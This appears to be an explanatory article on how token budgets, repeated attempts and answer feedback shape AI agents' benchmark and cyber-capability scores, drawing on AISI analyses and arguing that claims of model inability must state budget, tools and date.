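In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, while in the rest it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved". On Humanity's Last Exam, being able to submit more answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback also helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. Such feedback is realistic for tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and for breaking into computer systems, where an attacker usually finds out whether an attempt worked.

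McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model got no feedback. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The scores therefore describe what a user could get by recognising the right answer among several. This is easy for a program that either works or doesn't, but hard for medical advice.

The testers can also divide a budget among independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it:

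| Benchmark | One long run | At least one success in ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

(For HealthBench, success means a score above the median.)

Short runs helped most on questions the agent could answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, ten runs were better than one only when the total budget was close to the maximum, because with smaller budgets each run ended too early. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one.

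A single run can also go on for too long. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved a lot at first, but the gains shrank until one long run was worse than independent attempts with the same total number of tokens. It also reports that human contestants kept improving where the agents didn't. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to try both one long run and several independent ones.

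### Twenty attempts at five per cent

If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has probability $p = 0.05$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, someone who can try $k = 20$ times has a probability of $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$ of getting at least one success.

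The calculation requires the success rate on that task, but a benchmark score is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model tries every task once and solves 5% of them. With 20 attempts at each task, it would solve 64% if all the tasks are equally hard for it, but still only 5% if it always solves one task in 20 and can never solve the others. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that $n$ attempts per task don't determine the success rate for more than $n$ attempts, however many tasks the benchmark contains.

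AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The tokens for one long run would cover 25 short ones. If every short run at the same task had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%, well above the long run's 30%. The small gains from splitting the budget on the software benchmarks suggest that short runs usually don't do this well, because they mostly solve the same easier tasks again.

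### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test a few skills in a self-contained setup. In its July analysis, AISI reported that for about 8% of these tasks, models succeeded only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Some tasks took up to 50 million.

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI summarises a model's cyber ability by its time horizon at a success rate of 80%, a stricter standard than the 50% used in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. For the best recent models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the horizon at the lower budget doubled every 4.7 months. Raising the budget for the same models therefore increased the horizon as much as about 13 months of progress at that rate would.

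For models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, a quantity that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper.

The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is therefore an extrapolation beyond the longest task. According to the same post, AISI had kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens, although it understates what models can do, because without it the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The later analysis used a statistical method that allows for runs the limit cut short. We can safely conclude that the horizon is much longer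 at the higher budget, but the sevenfold estimate is less certain.

Success on a horizon curve may fall with task length because an agent has more chances to make a mistake, or because the longer tasks in the collection happen to be harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a curve fitted across different tasks can't separate these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task for more information.

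### How tokens grow with human time

AISI's explanation for these results is that longer tasks need more tokens. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, and for each one found the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens $N$ was related to the human time $h$ by a power law:

$$N = c\,h^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

Here $c$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if $\alpha$ is 0.7, it needs 1.6 times as many. A fixed budget therefore tends to cut off the longest tasks first, which makes them look harder than they are.

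AISI illustrates the law by saying that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions. These examples don't fit the exponent well, because it implies that a task 60 times as long should take only 18 to 60 times as many tokens. If the one-minute task took 5,000 tokens, the hour-long one should take between 88,000 and 300,000.

Individual tasks can also be far from the trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt with no more than 2.5 million tokens. But no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million. AISI estimates that this exercise would take an expert about 20 hours, at most two and a half times as long as the six narrow tasks, yet it took at least 12 times as many tokens. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber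 Attack Scenarios*, put the expert's time at 14 hours.

The Last Ones is a simulated network attack with 32 steps. In the earlier paper, raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens increased models' progress by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running them. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version's performance levelled off within the tested range as the token budget grew, whereas the April version was still improving at the limit. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI doesn't conclude that the model could attack a well-defended one.

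*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar power law between the time humans took to solve mathematics problems and the tokens models used per correct answer, but a different reason for failure. Most of the exponents were below 1, meaning that token use grew more slowly than human time. The models' main weakness on harder problems was a sharp drop in success rate, so further attempts may help more than a higher token limit on each run.

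### When more tokens change nothing

The clearest contrary result comes from a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes in January 2026. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI and its partners tested two open models, called E and F, on 40 cyber tasks from the Cybench benchmark. Doubling the token budget hardly changed the success rate, even though Model E had used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts.

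They also calculated the results for smaller budgets by counting only the successes that came before each hypothetical limit. Both models made most of their progress before 1 million tokens. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E spent its tokens on unproductive work. An agent that reaches the limit may therefore have failed for another reason.

Doubling the budget is a small change compared with AISI's twentyfold increase. In AISI's example of a rise from 5% to 30%, the budget doubles about 4.6 times, which gives roughly 5 percentage points per doubling. Model E gained less than that. AISI says in its March 2026 analysis that until late 2025 many models levelled off early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, and Model E seems to have had the same trouble. A flat curve for one model is therefore weak evidence of how its successors will respond to larger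 budgets.

Using more tokens doesn't make up for a weaker model either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares agents on a benchmark of defensive security work, where Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have gained from a larger budget. The paper warns that a DeepSeek model seemed to gain nothing from extra budget on another benchmark, Cybench, only because its original run had a low limit.

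AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An average score can hide this. If a new model is worse at a dangerous task, that doesn't reduce the risk while the old model is still available, because someone who wants the task done can use the old one.

### What a run costs

With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Twenty attempts at one task would therefore cost about $200, and never more than $1,200. At a success rate of 5%, the average cost per success is also

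$$\frac{\$10}{0.05} = \$200$$

A full test costs more than attempts at a single target because it covers many tasks. Five runs on each of AISI's 71 narrow tasks come to 355 runs, or about $3,550 per model at the average price per run.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March analysis, proposed using the cost per success to choose a budget. With a very low limit, almost every run fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lowers the cost at first, because more runs succeed, but later raises it again, because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular measured curves with this shape. The same trade-off exists outside cybersecurity. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) note in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* that a larger budget raises both the success rate and the energy that each failed run consumes.

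A safety test may need a larger token budget than the one with the lowest cost per success. A company automating routine work will stop adding tokens when they cost more than they return, but a government preparing for an attack by another state has to assume that the attacker will spend much more than the most economical amount.

### Safe because it can't

If a model's abilities depend on its token budget, a claim that it can't do something is incomplete unless it states the budget. This affects an argument developers sometimes make, that a model is safe to release because it can't do a certain dangerous thing. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals or on safeguards that somebody might get around.

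A claim that a model can't do a task first needs to specify a token limit and a number of attempts. It also needs many failed attempts as evidence, because a model that can sometimes do the task may still fail repeatedly. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. If a model fails all of 100 test attempts, this shows only that its success rate is below about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show by testing alone that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance, the tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row, which would cost around $58,000 at AISI's average price.

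The statement also has to name the tools and surrounding software. In the joint exercise, removing one programming tool on the easier of the two benchmarks increased token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. Both models found other ways to run programs, so their success rates fell much less than one might expect from those increases. A budget that is generous with one set of tools can be far too small with another. The budget an agent needs also depends on whether it learns that an attempt has failed.

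Testers also have to specify who would be paying for the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets show what people with few resources could do, while high budgets show what a well-funded group could do. A weaker model may also match a stronger one if somebody spends enough on running it. MIRI estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to reach the same score, though the rate varies between tasks and the top scores still require large amounts of both. Jones found a factor of 15 in the board game Hex. A developer's finding that a small model can't do something at one budget may therefore not hold for a user prepared to pay 25 times as much.

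Finally, the statement needs an expiry date, because prices fall. AISI's maximum of $60 for 50 million tokens is $1.20 per million, so a run of a billion tokens would cost $1,200. Epoch AI has already seen a model make use of that many on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs. If, for illustration, prices fell each year to a third of the previous year's level, the same run would cost about $44 after three years. Many more people could then afford to find out what the same model can do.

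Claims that AI is still worse than human experts should include the same details. In the original PaperBench study, people scored about twice as high as the best agent. They also had four times as long, according to joelbkr's blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. That may have been fair in April 2025, when agents stopped improving after a few hours, but joelbkr argues that later models could use the extra time well.

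### No test covers every budget

A critic can reply that the demand for larger token budgets never ends. Someone could always use more tokens than the testers did, and a performance curve that is flat up to 50 million tokens might rise again at 500 million. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving well past the largest amount of computation they used on any task in training, which makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder.

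The critic is right that tests can't show inability at every budget, but a safety argument only needs to cover the budgets that potential attackers could afford before the next review. AISI is working on what it calls *minimum informative budgets*, found by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. If a model's performance levels off at a budget well below what an attacker could afford, that is real evidence of inability, provided that the testers have also tried independent attempts, good tools and different ways of managing the context.

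If a model's performance is still improving at the highest token budget the testers can pay for, they can't claim that it would fail with a larger one. A company that runs the model on its own computers can then hold each customer to the tested budget, though it would have to stop customers from using several accounts to get around the limit. It can't impose any limit once it has published the model's weights.

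### Forecasts from cheaper runs

AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles, so the simplest way to predict the results of an expensive run is to extend that trend. In the example of 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, the trend reaches 60% at about 2.4 billion. But success can't exceed 100%, so the trend must eventually level off, and the earlier data don't show where. AISI says it is developing better methods to forecast high-budget results.

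Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a small sample of attempts to forecast success over a very large number. Their method assumes that success rates across tasks follow a particular family of distributions, and it allocates more of the sample to harder tasks, where a few attempts give the least information. Because the forecast depends on the assumed distribution, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* recommends reading it alongside the full range of values that fit the data. In the earlier example with one attempt per task, that range runs from 5% to 64%, which is too wide to support a decision.

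*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models can forecast a single run's best later score after seeing the first 5% to 20% of its budget. AISI has also released a program that decides when to stop a test. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the program stops where the estimates are already precise or stable and continues where they are still uncertain. This saves money for the difficult tasks, but it can't reveal a success that would have come only with a much larger budget.

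Readers can make such forecasts themselves only if developers publish the budgets. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources of results on these seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements, system cards (the documents that describe a model's tests and risks) and public rankings. Of these sources, 42 (69%) gave no token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task. Anthropic gave a budget of 1 million tokens per task for Mythos Preview on TerminalBench, while the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark shows no limit of any kind. By July, AISI was reporting that leading providers had begun to adopt better reporting practices for test-time compute, but it didn't name them.
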